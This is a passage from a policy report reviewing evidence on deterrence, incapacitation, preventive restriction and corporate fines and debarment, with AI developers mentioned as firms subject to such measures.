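Lee and McCrary found that the odds of offending fell by only about 2 percent at the age of criminal majority, and their data ruled out a fall of 11 percent or more. They calculated that the elasticity of offending with respect to sentence length, which is the percentage change in offending for each 1 percent increase in the sentence, is no stronger than −0.13 for young offenders. Roodman describes a similar study by Randi Hjalmarsson, who used a national survey in which young people reported their own crimes.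 Only thefts of $50 or less dropped noticeably at the age of criminal majority, and that drop could easily have been due to chance.

These are probably the cleanest comparisons in the deterrence literature, since nobody chooses when to turn 18. But they study teenagers with arrest records, an unusual group that may be the least inclined to weigh a sentence extending years into the future. Drago and colleagues name poor self-control as the leading explanation for the result, so adults might respond more.

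### Suspended sentences in Italy

The strongest evidence for deterrence comes from adults. In July 2006 the Italian parliament cut three years from the sentences of most prisoners to relieve overcrowding, and almost 22,000 people left prison on 1 August. Under the pardon, anyone who committed another sufficiently serious crime within five years would have to serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one.

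Two men serving three-year sentences for similar offences might have been freed by the pardon on the same day, one with 6 months left to serve and the other with 24. If they reoffended, the second man would face 18 more months in prison than the first. Drago and colleagues used differences of this kind among 25,814 former inmates. Each additional month of suspended sentence reduced the chance of a return to prison within about seven months by 0.16 percentage points, from a base of roughly 12 percent. At that rate, the second man would be 2.9 percentage points less likely to return than the first, a reduction of nearly a quarter. The elasticity of reoffending with respect to expected punishment is −0.74.

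The main difficulty with this design is that a man with more time suspended had also spent less time in prison. If overcrowded prisons made inmates more likely to offend, the man released earlier may have behaved better because he had spent 18 fewer months in one. Earlier evidence is mixed. Chen and Shapiro found that American prisoners held at higher security levels offended more after release, while Ilyana Kuziemko found in Georgia that a longer stay reduced reoffending. If Kuziemko's result holds in Italy, the estimate understates deterrence. Roodman thinks deterrence is the better explanation here, and that seems right, but he doubts that the result would apply to an ordinary change in sentencing law. Each former inmate in Italy knew exactly how many months the state could reimpose, whereas most people have only a vague idea of how a legislature has changed the penalty for theft.

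Drago and colleagues also found that the threat did not seem to deter people whose original sentences had been relatively long. Long sentences usually follow serious crimes, so the average effect may be a poor guide to how serious offenders would respond.

### How likely punishment is

By these estimates, a 10 percent increase in the expected sentence reduces reoffending by 7.4 percent among pardoned Italians and offending by at most 1.3 percent among young Floridians. Roodman converts the original three-strikes result to a 1.2 percent reduction, and he doubts the effect is even that large. The smaller figures are more plausible for penalties that most people learn about only indirectly.

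All of these studies vary the size of the penalty, *S*, and leave the probability of punishment, *p*, about the same. In the simple condition *pS* ≥ *b*, a 10 percent increase in either has the same effect, but real offenders do not seem to behave that way. Reviewing the research, Durlauf and Nagin conclude that the certainty of punishment has a large deterrent effect, with more police presence consistently associated with less crime, and that deterrence can hardly justify very long mandatory sentences. The difference makes sense if people heavily discount the later years of a sentence, or if the first year is the worst.

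After Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967 made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08 percent alcohol in the blood, deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell noticeably, then began to climb back towards their old level. H. Laurence Ross, whose history of such laws Roodman summarises, suggested that publicity had led drivers to overestimate their risk of being caught until they learned from experience that it was lower. In 1970 the police carried out only one breath test for every two million vehicle miles.

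### Changing who is in prison

In 2001 Maryland's sentencing commission told judges to stop considering a defendant's juvenile record at the age of 23 instead of 26. Defendants aged 23 to 25 with juvenile records then received sentences that were 222 days shorter on average. Owens (2009), in *More Time, Less Crime?*, found that during the days they would otherwise have spent in prison, the police arrested them for an average of 2.8 criminal acts each. She estimated that each was involved in 1.4 to 1.6 serious crimes in that time, equivalent to about 2.3 to 2.6 a year. Roodman (2017), in *Incapacitation*, puts her annual figure at 2.9.

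Owens followed individuals, so the people released early almost certainly committed these crimes. But most offences do not lead to an arrest, so the total depends on an adjustment for unsolved crime. A count of one person's crimes also does not show whether somebody else would have committed them if that person had been in prison.

The Italian pardon avoids both difficulties, because researchers can compare the whole country's crime rate before and after it. The prison population fell by 21,863, or 36 percent, between August and September 2006. Buonanno and Raphael (2013), in *Incarceration and Incapacitation*, found that crime jumped at the same time, mainly theft and robbery. The increase amounted to 14 to 18 crimes for each year of prison that the pardon cancelled. If all 21,863 people had stayed free for a year, that would be 306,000 to 394,000 crimes.

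The pardon left the penalties for everyone else unchanged, so general deterrence should have stayed much the same. The people it released faced the special threat that Drago and colleagues studied, which presumably deterred some of them. When Buonanno and Raphael corrected for this, the estimate rose to between 17 and 21 crimes a year. The increase implies that, in this population, even such an unusually vivid threat prevented only about a sixth of the crimes that prison would have prevented.

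Italian prisons then filled up again, and by December 2008 the incarceration rate was almost back to its old level. As they filled, crime fell by 22 to 46 crimes a year for each additional prisoner, more than each release had added. Most of the new prisoners were not people who had been pardoned. By the end of 2007, 27,010 people had been pardoned, and only 5,529 of them had returned to custody. Buonanno and Raphael infer that the new prisoners were more active criminals than those released. Age may be part of the reason, since the average person released was nearly 39.

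If a pardon makes potential offenders expect another, it could weaken deterrence across the country and inflate the estimate. Buonanno and Raphael consider this unlikely for 2006, because parliament needed a two-thirds majority and the release had removed the overcrowding that prompted it. Barbarino and Mastrobuoni (2014), in *The Incapacitation Effect of Incarceration*, addressed the problem more directly using eight earlier pardons passed between 1962 and 1990. A national pardon changes expectations everywhere but releases more people into some regions than others. If crime rises most where the most prisoners return, a nationwide loss of deterrence cannot explain the difference. They too found a substantial effect, and calculated that mass pardons were an expensive way to relieve overcrowding. Their comparison assumes that each pardon changed expectations equally across regions. Amnesties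 or pardons came about every three years in that period, so offenders had many opportunities to learn to predict them.

### Long terms for Dutch habitual offenders

A Dutch law of 2001 allowed judges to imprison habitual offenders for about two years instead of the usual two months or so. On average, these offenders had 31 previous convictions and, in one survey, admitted to 256 crimes a year, mostly to pay for drugs. Ten cities began using the law first, and the rest of the country followed after 2004.

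*Preventing crime through selective incapacitation* (Vollaard 2013) compared 31 cities that applied the law at different times and to different extents, and found that it reduced theft by 25 percent. According to Roodman, imprisoning one person under the law prevented 3.66 thefts and similar crimes a month, or 44 a year. Buonanno and Raphael put the figure at 50 to 60 reported thefts a year. Violent crime did not change visibly.

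The ten pilot cities were not a random sample. Before the law, they had about 50 percent more crime than the other cities, and crime may fall faster from a high level for reasons unrelated to the law. In a summary of an earlier draft, Vollaard answered that cities did not base the timing of the policy, or how often they used it, on local crime trends. That eases the concern, but Roodman still ranks the study among the weaker natural experiments he reviewed. A tenfold increase in the sentence can also deter as well as incapacitate, so Buonanno and Raphael describe the result as a combined effect. People with thirty-one convictions seem hard to deter, so incapacitation probably accounts for most of the effect, though Vollaard's comparison of cities cannot establish the share.

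Whether the policy paid for itself is also in dispute. Vollaard's earlier draft estimated that its benefits were at least twice its costs. *Selectively Incapacitating Frequent Offenders* (Blokland and Nieuwbeerta, 2007) simulated selective prison policies using Dutch criminal histories and found that the cost of imprisonment typically exceeded the gain from the crimes prevented. The simulated policies varied in how many offenders the courts selected and how accurately, and a policy aimed only at people with dozens of convictions is close to the most favourable case.

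### Diminishing returns to wider imprisonment

Vollaard found that the benefit of each additional prisoner shrank as cities applied the law to more of their repeat offenders. This happens because courts and police start with the most active criminals, so each extension of the policy brings in people who commit fewer crimes. Buonanno and Raphael found the same pattern in Italy. Among provinces with similar crime rates, the pardon raised crime much less in those that had imprisoned more people beforehand.

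The effects are smaller still in the United States, which imprisons far more of its population than either country. California began reducing its prison population in October 2011, when a reform called realignment moved people convicted of less serious offences to county jails and made more use of other sanctions. Steven Raphael and Magnus Lofstrom estimated the effect by comparing California with a weighted average of other states. In Roodman's reworking of their estimates, each year of imprisonment avoided led to 1.5 burglaries, 1.2 vehicle thefts and 4.0 other thefts, and essentially no violent crime. He warns that the result depends heavily on the weight given to Nevada, where crime rose at the same time, either by coincidence or because some Californian offenders crossed the border. A comparison between Californian counties gave about the same figure for vehicle theft, so he accepts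 it.

| Setting | People freed or confined | Crimes per person per year | Inmates per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, from 2001 (Vollaard) | Habitual offenders | 44 to 60 thefts | 124 |
| Italy, 2006 (Buonanno and Raphael) | Most prisoners with under three years left | 14 to 18 crimes | 103 |
| California, 2011 (Roodman) | People convicted of less serious offences | 6.7 property crimes | About 700 (United States) |
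| Maryland, 2001 (Owens) | 23- to 25-year-olds with juvenile records | 2.3 to 2.6 serious crimes | About 700 (United States) |

The rows count different offences, so the table allows only rough comparisons between them. The comparisons within the Netherlands and within Italy are better evidence because the police in each country recorded crime in much the same way throughout.

When imprisoning more people brings diminishing returns, the average benefit can appear to justify imprisoning too many. Suppose that imprisoning the 100 most active thieves in a city for a year prevents 50 thefts each, and imprisoning the next 100 prevents 10 each. If a year in prison costs as much as 20 thefts, imprisoning all 200 passes the incapacitation condition because it prevents an average of 30 thefts per prisoner, but the city loses money on each of the second hundred.

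Incapacitation also prevents less crime in the later years of a long sentence. Because reoffending falls sharply with age, the US National Academies concluded that long sentences are an inefficient way to incapacitate people, unless courts reserve them for those who are extremely dangerous or offend at very high rates.

### When someone else takes the prisoner's place

Imprisoning an active offender can also fail to prevent a crime because somebody else commits it. The economist Isaac Ehrlich, in *On the Usefulness of Controlling Individuals* (1981), treated crime as a market, in which the number of offences depends on how much they pay as well as on who is free to commit them. If the police remove some drug dealers, drugs become scarcer and the price rises. The remaining dealers then sell more and newcomers enter the trade.

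Ordinary supply and demand analysis gives the size of this offset. Let *x* be the share of dealers that the police remove. Let *σ* be the percentage by which other sellers, old and new, increase their sales when the price rises by 1 percent, and *η* the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. Sales then fall by

*xη*/(*η* + *σ*).

If the police imprison a tenth of all dealers, with *σ* at 4.5 and *η* at 0.5, the price rises by 2 percent and sales fall by 1 percent. Other dealers replace nine-tenths of the sales that the prisoners would have made. Incapacitation would reduce sales more if buyers were much more sensitive to price or new dealers were much harder to find.

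The threat of prison also applies to the newcomers who replace imprisoned dealers. In the extreme case where an unlimited number of people will sell drugs at the current price, imprisoning dealers affects sales only through the fear it causes. A higher expected penalty would still reduce sales, because every seller would demand a higher price for the risk.

Many crimes have no such market. When the state imprisons a man who beats his wife, it creates no vacancy for another man to fill. Burglary and car theft fall in between, because thieves need buyers for what they steal, but one thief's arrest only slightly improves the opportunities for others. According to a report excerpted by Drug Policy Facts, the replacement effect is largely limited to market crimes such as drug dealing and the sale of stolen goods. The report adds that during the crack epidemic the new dealers could be younger and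 more violent than those in prison, in which case incapacitation made matters worse.

The Italian and Dutch results help show how far replacement extends to theft. Theft and robbery jumped immediately after the Italian pardon. If other thieves had fully replaced those in prison, the released thieves would have crowded them out and the total would have stayed level. Slower replacement remains possible, since recruiting a new thief may take longer than a month or two, but the fall in theft in Dutch cities lasted for years.

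Roodman attributes 2.8 arrests a year to each person in the Maryland study, 1.65 of them for drug offences. If those people had stayed in prison, other dealers would probably have made many of the same sales, so the benefit of confining them comes mostly from preventing their other crimes.

### Frequent crimes with small gains

The Dutch offenders needed 50 to 100 euros a day for drugs and spent about four months of each year in jail. They committed 256 crimes a year, or about one per day of freedom, so the typical gain was perhaps 50 to 100 euros. If two years in prison were as bad for them as losing 20,000 euros, any chance of that sentence above 1 in 200 would outweigh a gain of 100 euros. The available penalty was far larger than the gain, but they offended anyway, whether because they thought capture unlikely, cared little about the future or were addicted.

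He is therefore not undeterrable in the sense used here, and neither are most of the people in these studies. The weak deterrence among Florida teenagers is evidence about how people respond to distant and uncertain penalties, but not about how they respond when an offence would be worth committing even if punishment were certain. The strong response among pardoned Italians is not evidence about that case either, because a few additional months in prison can change the decision only of someone who was close to indifferent.

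The estimates of incapacitation have a similar limit. A court can use a daily thief's record to guess how many thefts another year in prison would prevent, but someone who would commit one enormous fraud and nothing else has no such record. The value of restricting that person depends on how likely the fraud is and how much harm it would cause, and none of these researchers set out to measure either. The Italian parliament also excluded people convicted of terrorism, kidnapping and offences involving organised crime from the 2006 pardon, so the releases provide no evidence about the prisoners whose crimes were likely to be the most lucrative or destructive. Even if it had released them, a few extra catastrophic crimes would have been almost impossible to distinguish from chance in national statistics, whereas several hundred thousand extra thefts were easy to see.

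## Predicting who will offend and restricting them before they do

If a man would poison a city's reservoir once and commit no other crime, confining him afterwards prevents no further crime. If no threat would have deterred him, only a restriction already in place could have protected the city. Someone therefore has to predict which people or activities are dangerous enough to restrict.

### When the law should act before harm

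Shavell wrote about the timing of legal intervention several times. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, the stage of intervention and who intervenes. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) develops the same outline and distinguishes three stages. The state can prevent an act, for example by fencing in a reservoir. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, for example by fining a hotel that has no sprinklers. Or it can wait for harm and then make the person responsible pay.

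Prevention becomes attractive when penalties work badly, either because offenders are hard to identify or because they have too little to lose. Polluters of a reservoir are hard to catch, and a fence costs less than stationing police around the water. If a firm with few assets could do great damage, a court order stopping the dangerous activity will protect people better than the threat of a fine the firm could never pay. But prevention can also be far too expensive, as it would be if the state put a police officer in every car to stop bad driving.

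The main argument for waiting is that the state often knows too little to act early. It may not know how dangerous an exposed live wire is until somebody steps on it. Shavell thinks that if the state can't tell which gun carriers will threaten someone, it may do best to let people carry guns and punish those who brandish them. Where the state knows more than the public, as it might about a carcinogenic insecticide, it has more reason to act early, although a warning may be enough if it can reach the users cheaply.

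When an offender cannot be deterred and the first offence would be irreparable, these considerations conflict, because only prevention can work but the state may know very little about who is dangerous. That ignorance makes prevention more expensive and less fair, but it does not make punishment more effective.

Two decades earlier, Shavell had compared the costs of acting early and late. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what liability and regulation each cost to run. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) expresses the first three mathematically. In the model, firms choose how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. Under liability, a firm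 pays for the harm it does, but only if somebody sues and only up to the value of its assets. Under regulation, every firm must meet a safety standard before it can operate, and the standard is the same for all firms because the regulator knows the average risk but not each firm's.

An example, with numbers that are not Shavell's, shows the errors that each system produces. Suppose that spending *x* thousand dollars on care reduces the probability of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*). An accident does $4,000 of harm at half the firms and $196,000 at the other half. If *h* is the harm in thousands of dollars, the ideal level of care minimises *x* + *h*/(1 + *x*), which gives *x* = √*h* − 1. A firm that faces liability minimises the same expression, but with *h* replaced by the amount it expects to pay after an accident.

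| System (amounts in thousands of dollars) | Care by low-risk firm | Care by high-risk firm | Average cost of care and accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 13 | 15.0 |
| Uniform standard | 9 | 9 | 19.0 |
| Liability, assets of 100 | 1 | 9 | 15.8 |
| Liability, assets of 25 | 1 | 4 | 23.1 |
| Liability, assets of 100, victims sue one time in four | 0 | 4 | 23.6 |

Liability is better than regulation when firms can pay for about half of the worst harm and cannot escape a lawsuit, but worse when they have little to lose or victims rarely sue. Shavell finds that using both is usually best, with a lower safety standard than regulation alone would need, because the fear of liability leads the riskier firms to do more than the standard requires. If that fear is weak enough, liability adds nothing and regulation should be used alone. The extreme case is an offender whom liability cannot deter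 at all. Even then, a uniform standard is wasteful because it makes the low-risk firm spend $9,000 on care when $1,000 would be enough.

### How much crime a prison term prevents

The state could avoid that waste if it knew who was dangerous. In criminal justice, the attempt to find out began with a formula. In 1973 Avi-Itzhak and Shinnar published a mathematical model of crime and prison, and Shinnar and Shinnar, in *The Effects of the Criminal Justice System on the Control of Crime*, presented it as a remedy for a debate in which hardly anyone could estimate what a policy would achieve or cost. According to the model, the share of an offender's crimes that remains when the state uses prison is

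1/(1 + *λqJS*).

Here *λ* is the number of crimes the offender commits per year while free, *q* is the probability that a crime leads to a conviction, and *J* is the probability that a conviction leads to prison. *S*, which earlier stood for the loss to the offender, is now the average time served in years.

The offender alternates between freedom and prison. While free, he commits *λ* crimes a year, each with a probability *qJ* of sending him to prison, so he stays free for 1/(*λqJ*) years on average. He then spends *S* years in prison. Dividing the time free by the length of the whole cycle gives the formula.

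Suppose an offender commits 10 crimes a year while free, each crime carries a 5 percent chance of prison, and he serves two years each time. Then *λqJS* is 10 × 0.05 × 2, or 1, and half of his crimes remain. On average, he alternates between two years free and two years in prison. Doubling the sentence to four years would leave a third of his crimes.

The same policy prevents a much smaller share of the crime when people rarely offend. For a person who would commit one crime in 50 years, *λ* is 0.02, and 99.8 percent of the crime remains. Even if every crime led to a ten-year sentence, 83 percent would remain. Confinement after conviction can therefore reduce burglary a great deal but rare disasters very little.

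The model leaves out deterrence and assumes that nobody replaces the prisoner and that *λ* stays constant. Measuring *λ* is also hard, even for people who offend often. Bhati (2007) observes that any count of the crimes a prison term averted depends on a guess about what the prisoner would have done outside. Laqueur's article on the rise of incapacitation reviews the search for *λ* and argues that evidence from New York City counts against incapacitation as the main cause of falling crime. That evidence includes declines in returns to prison and in arrests of people on probation. If the same people offend less when their surroundings change, an estimate of *λ* from one decade may be inaccurate for the next.

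### Choosing the most active offenders

By the formula, a year in prison prevents as many crimes as the prisoner would otherwise have committed, which might be 19 for one person and one for another. A state that could tell these people apart could reduce crime without building more prisons. Peter Greenwood and Allan Abrahamse proposed this approach, called selective incapacitation, in *Selective Incapacitation* (1982), a RAND Corporation report.

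Greenwood and Abrahamse used a survey in which about 2,200 prison and jail inmates in California, Michigan and Texas described their own crimes. A small minority of the robbers and burglars reported far more crimes than the rest. Greenwood and Abrahamse identified seven characteristics that were more common among these men, including an earlier conviction for the same offence, a conviction before the age of 16, recent drug use and long spells without work. They classified an inmate with four or more as high-rate. They calculated that longer terms for high-rate robbers and shorter terms for the others could reduce robbery in California by roughly 15 to 20 percent without increasing the number of robbers in prison.

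Christy Visher reanalysed the survey for a National Research Council panel in 1986. The estimates of *λ* depended heavily on how researchers interpreted ambiguous answers from a few inmates who reported enormous numbers of crimes. With different interpretations, the predicted fall in robbery in California was smaller, and there was no comparable fall in the other two states. Greenwood and Susan Turner then examined what the California inmates did after release, in *Selective Incapacitation Revisited* (1987), and found that the seven facts predicted later arrests only weakly.

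There were two reasons to expect this. The scale described the past of people already in prison, which is easier than predicting the future of people who might be sent there. The survey also relied on inmates who had nothing to lose by admitting juvenile convictions and drug use, whereas defendants would have reason to lie once their answers could add years to a sentence. The observation that a few people commit a large share of common crimes has held up. The Dutch policy on habitual offenders used that fact with a simpler test, a long list of convictions. Courts could check the list, but offenders met the test only after committing a great many offences.

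### Prediction by algorithm

Modern methods predict better, at least for common outcomes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home before trial. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers used the records of about 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 to train an algorithm to predict that risk from the current charge and the defendant's criminal record.

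Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, and judges may have jailed some of them for reasons missing from the records, such as their behaviour in court. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges release many more people than others, although they see similar defendants. They took the people whom the most lenient judges had released, had the algorithm choose the riskiest of them for jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results. This comparison needs outcomes only for people who were released.

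In their simulations, the algorithm reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without changing the number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent. A real court would get the simulated gains only if its judges followed the algorithm's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule a risk score and found that 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it.

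About 15 percent of released defendants in New York failed to appear, so the algorithm had many thousands of cases to learn from. Serious violence is much rarer. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski, Jelveh and colleagues used Chicago police records to predict who would be shot. Of the 500 people at highest predicted risk, almost 13 percent were shot within 18 months, a rate 128 times that of the average resident. Even so, 87 percent were not shot. A city can offer help to likely victims with little risk of wronging them, but an equally accurate list of future gunmen would be much harder to use, because most of the people on it would not go on to shoot anyone.

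### The arithmetic of false positives

Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 actors would commit a serious offence. A test identifies 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others.

| | Would offend | Would not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test is right about most people in both groups, but 93 percent of those it flags are false positives because harmless people are so numerous. Restricting everyone it flags means restricting 1,070 people to prevent 80 offences, or 13.4 restrictions per offence prevented. The incapacitation condition therefore holds only if the harm from one offence is more than about 13 times the burden of one restriction. If restrictions fail a fifth of the time, the figure rises to about 17.

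Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the remaining offenders. If the test wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless people instead of 10 percent, it would flag 179 people in all, and restricting them would be justified if an offence did at least 2.2 times as much harm as a restriction. Restricting everyone the original test cleared would prevent the last 20 offences but require another 8,930 restrictions, or 447 per offence.

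The ratio becomes much worse as offences become rarer. If one person in 10,000 is an offender, a population of a million would contain 100 offenders. The original test would flag 80 of them along with 99,990 harmless people, so each offence prevented would require 1,251 restrictions. But if each restriction costs $10,000, the policy still pays for itself when an offence would do more than $12.5 million of harm, as poisoning a reservoir easily could.

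These calculations assume that the test's error rates are known. Researchers can measure them for burglary or missed court dates by following people and counting outcomes. They can't do this for an offence that has never happened, or has happened only twice, so both the 80 percent and the 1 percent would be guesses. A cost-benefit analysis that multiplies an enormous harm by a guessed probability will justify almost any restriction if the guess is high enough.

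### Restricting people for what they have not done

Even if the numbers were reliable, many people would object to restricting 1,250 harmless people to stop one offender. The state normally takes away someone's liberty because of something he did, and these people have done nothing.

Better prediction would answer part of this objection by reducing mistakes, but it would not answer the complaint that a person who has not yet offended can still decide not to. On this view, the state should treat people as capable of obeying the law, and locking someone up because of a forecast treats him like a dangerous object. The legal scholar Stephen Morse (1999), in *Neither Desert nor Disease*, describes how American law reflects this view. It allows the state to confine people who deserve punishment and people whose mental disorder makes them dangerous and not responsible for their actions, but neither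 category covers someone who is dangerous, sane and so far innocent.

Defenders of preventive restriction reply that states already confine innocent people in quarantine. Few would insist that a traveller with a deadly infection be free to board a train. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman made this comparison in *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1979), and Derk Pereboom later built a general theory of criminal justice on it in *Living without Free Will* (2001). Pereboom doubts that anyone deserves punishment in the usual sense, so he needs a justification for confinement that does not depend on guilt. Quarantine is not meant to make people suffer, so on the same reasoning preventive confinement should be as short and comfortable as safety allows.

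But an infected traveller can spread the disease without choosing to, while a potential offender does harm only if he chooses to. Quarantine also usually ends within weeks, and a blood test can show that the danger has passed. A person confined because of a forecast has no equivalent test, since he cannot commit the crime while confined and so cannot show that he would have refrained. Bhati faced a similar difficulty in counting averted crimes. Without a fixed limit or some way to earn release, the confinement could last for life.

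The United States Supreme Court accepted a narrower form of preventive confinement in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). It upheld a federal law that allows judges to hold dangerous defendants before trial, reasoning that this is regulation and not punishment. The law's safeguards matter more than that label, which makes little difference to the person detained. The law applied only after an arrest for a serious crime, it required a hearing, and a trial would end the detention.

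Licensing avoids most of the objection. A state that bars people from flying passenger aircraft until they pass an examination accuses no one, treats everyone alike and tells each person how to end the restriction. But an examination tests competence better than intentions. A pilot who plans to crash the plane can pass it, so licensing works better against carelessness or ignorance than against someone who expects a large gain from doing harm.

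### Restricting the activity instead of the person

A fence around the reservoir stops the poisoner without anyone having to identify him. Shavell also gives the example of a toll gate at a tunnel entrance, which keeps out lorries with hazardous cargo whatever their drivers intend. Withholding an AI model from release until it has passed safety tests is the same general kind of restriction.

Such measures still require a prediction, but about an activity instead of a person. That is often easier, because many people carry out the same activity and records show how dangerous it is on average. According to Shavell, safety regulators mostly act only where they can be fairly confident. They require a hotel to install sprinklers, which are easy to judge and check, but do not usually specify how much wood it may store in the basement. Early intervention against all conduct that might hurt somebody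 would overwhelm the authorities. Shavell guesses that the courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases as they do when they wait for accidents.

General restrictions impose costs on people who would have done no harm. In the example with 10,000 actors, suppose restricting one person individually costs $10,000, and a general rule costs each actor $500 in delay and inconvenience. The individual policy costs $10.7 million and prevents 80 offences, at about $134,000 each. The general rule costs $5 million and, if it works on everyone, prevents all 100, at $50,000 each. Under the general rule, 9,900 harmless people lose $500 each, whereas under the individual policy 990 lose $10,000 each. If the general rule cost more than about $1,340 per person, the individual policy would be cheaper per offence prevented.

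The general rule can easily exceed that limit when most people value the activity highly. A ban on chemistry would prevent some poisonings but deprive society of most of modern medicine. The state can reduce this loss by restricting only the most dangerous part of the activity, such as buying a particular poison, though a determined offender may then switch to a different one.

The harmless majority can also gain from a well-chosen rule. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider firms that hesitate to enter a useful business because courts might wrongly hold them liable for accidents. If the state learns in advance how risky the firms are and sets a safety standard accordingly, it can reduce or remove liability for those that comply. More firms may then enter the business than if the state relied on the courts alone.

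Instead of restricting everyone or relying on a forecast, the authorities can restrict people who commit an earlier and less harmful act, such as brandishing a gun. Such an act is evidence of danger, and it answers part of the moral objection because the person has done something. Suppose that asking for a restricted poison without a lawful reason is such an act, and that 60 of the 100 future offenders would do it but only 60 of the 9,900 others. The authorities would then restrict two people for every offence prevented, compared with 13 under the original test, but they would miss 40 offenders instead of 20. If each of those 40 could do irreparable harm, the city would still need a restriction on everyone, such as a fence.

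## Capped fines and market bans for firms, including AI developers

Firms are a useful test of deterrence and incapacitation because they cannot be imprisoned and limited liability caps what their owners can lose. The authorities can fine a firm, punish its managers or stop it from doing business. AI developers are companies too, so the record of fines and bans on other firms is some of the best evidence about how such measures would work on them.

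Corporate bans can incapacitate a firm partly or completely. Debarment stops a firm from winning public contracts but lets it sell to everyone else. A hospital excluded from a public health programme loses that programme's payments but can still treat private patients. Losing a licence can close a business that does only the licensed activity, and a court that dissolves a company ends its legal existence. The more completely a ban incapacitates a firm, the harder it is to undo. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, the firm had almost no business left.

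The US government and the World Bank differ on the purpose of debarment. American procurement rules require officials to use it only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment" (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Robalo, 2021, *Debarment and Collusion in Procurement Auctions*). In this report's terms, that is incapacitation. The World Bank, which has sanctioned more than 900 companies and individuals, mostly by debarring them, explicitly intends its bans to deter others as well.

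### When the threat of a ban deters bribery

In 2013 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime called debarment an effective tool against corruption. In *An Economic Analysis of Debarment*, Auriol and Søreide (2017) looked for evidence for this claim and found none, so they modeled how debarment should work.

In the model, the same firms compete repeatedly for government contracts. An official decides whether to hold a tender or give the contract directly to one firm. A firm can bribe her to skip the tender, which lets it charge the most the government is willing to pay. If the authorities discover the bribe, they permanently bar the firm from public contracts.

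Suppose, using illustrative numbers not taken from Auriol and Søreide, that in half of all periods the government has a contract that should go to tender. It will pay up to 100 for the contract, and each firm's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In the other periods, the official has good reason to skip the tender and gives a contract worth 80 to a firm chosen at random. A firm that faces no competition makes an average profit of half the contract's value.

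With ten bidders, an honest firm expects a profit of about 2.5 per period. A firm that bribes the official expects 27, before paying the bribe. If the authorities detect 30 percent of bribes, the corrupt firm runs a 15 percent risk of a ban in each period, because it pays a bribe in only half of the periods. The ban will deter the firm only if the firm values future profits enough. The last two columns of the table give the highest per-period discount rate at which the firm would stay honest when the bribe costs almost nothing.

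| Number of bidders | Honest firm's expected profit per tender | Price after a tender | Discount limit, 30% detection | Discount limit, certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.5% | 55% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 33.3 | 3.6% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 18.2 | 1.5% | 5.0% |

The threat of a ban weakens as the number of bidders grows because competition leaves honest firms with little profit to lose. Likewise, the threat of losing freedom could deter an individual offender only if he had lawful earnings. If ten firms compete, each discounts the future at 10 percent, and the only penalty is a ban from this one market, even certain detection would not stop them from paying bribes. Extending the ban to other governments and agencies would raise the maximum penalty, and Auriol and Søreide find that this deters bribery more strongly. They also suggest that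 fines and prison terms for the people involved might work far better than debarment.

A ban that fails to deter bribery still removes the firms that are caught. Suppose ten firms discount the future at 4 percent and the authorities detect 30 percent of bribes. At first all ten are willing to pay bribes, and the authorities ban them one at a time. Once only four are left, the bribery stops because each has enough honest profit to protect. But at a 15 percent chance of a ban per period, removing six firms takes 40 periods on average, and the government then has four bidders and an average price of 40 instead of 18.2. Auriol and Søreide warn that if detection is rare, a ban can do nothing except reduce competition.

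Even this slow improvement can be prevented if new firms replace the banned ones. If the banned firms depended on public contracts and went bankrupt, new firms might enter the market. If one entered for every firm banned, there would always be ten bidders, and the new firms would have the same reason to pay bribes. Where public contracts are a small part of the industry's business, the banned firms survive on private work and no new firms replace them, so the government has fewer suppliers to choose from.

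### Bans and fines in a laboratory

Cartels hide what they do, which makes it hard to measure how often a penalty deters them. Cerrone and colleagues therefore ran an experiment at the University of Bonn in which people acted as firms bidding for contracts. Each group had two strong bidders with low costs and two weak bidders with high costs. Before each auction, the strong bidders could agree not to compete. Some participants faced no sanction for this. For the rest, the experimenters detected half of the agreements and punished both members with a three-round ban, a six-round ban or a 24-point fine. They set the fine at 24 points to roughly match the three-round ban, which cost strong bidders an average of 8 points per round.

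| Sanction | Strong bidders choosing to collude | Average winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 70.7 |
| Three-round ban | 57.5% | 65.0 |
| Fine of 24 points | 48.4% | 50.9 |
| Six-round ban | 22.6% | 43.7 |

All the sanctions reduced collusion. The six-round ban reduced it most, but it also cost offenders more than the fine did. When the ban and the fine cost the same, Cerrone and colleagues found no difference in collusion that was consistent across their statistical tests. Firms in this experiment seem to have responded mainly to the size of the loss, whether it came from a ban or a fine.

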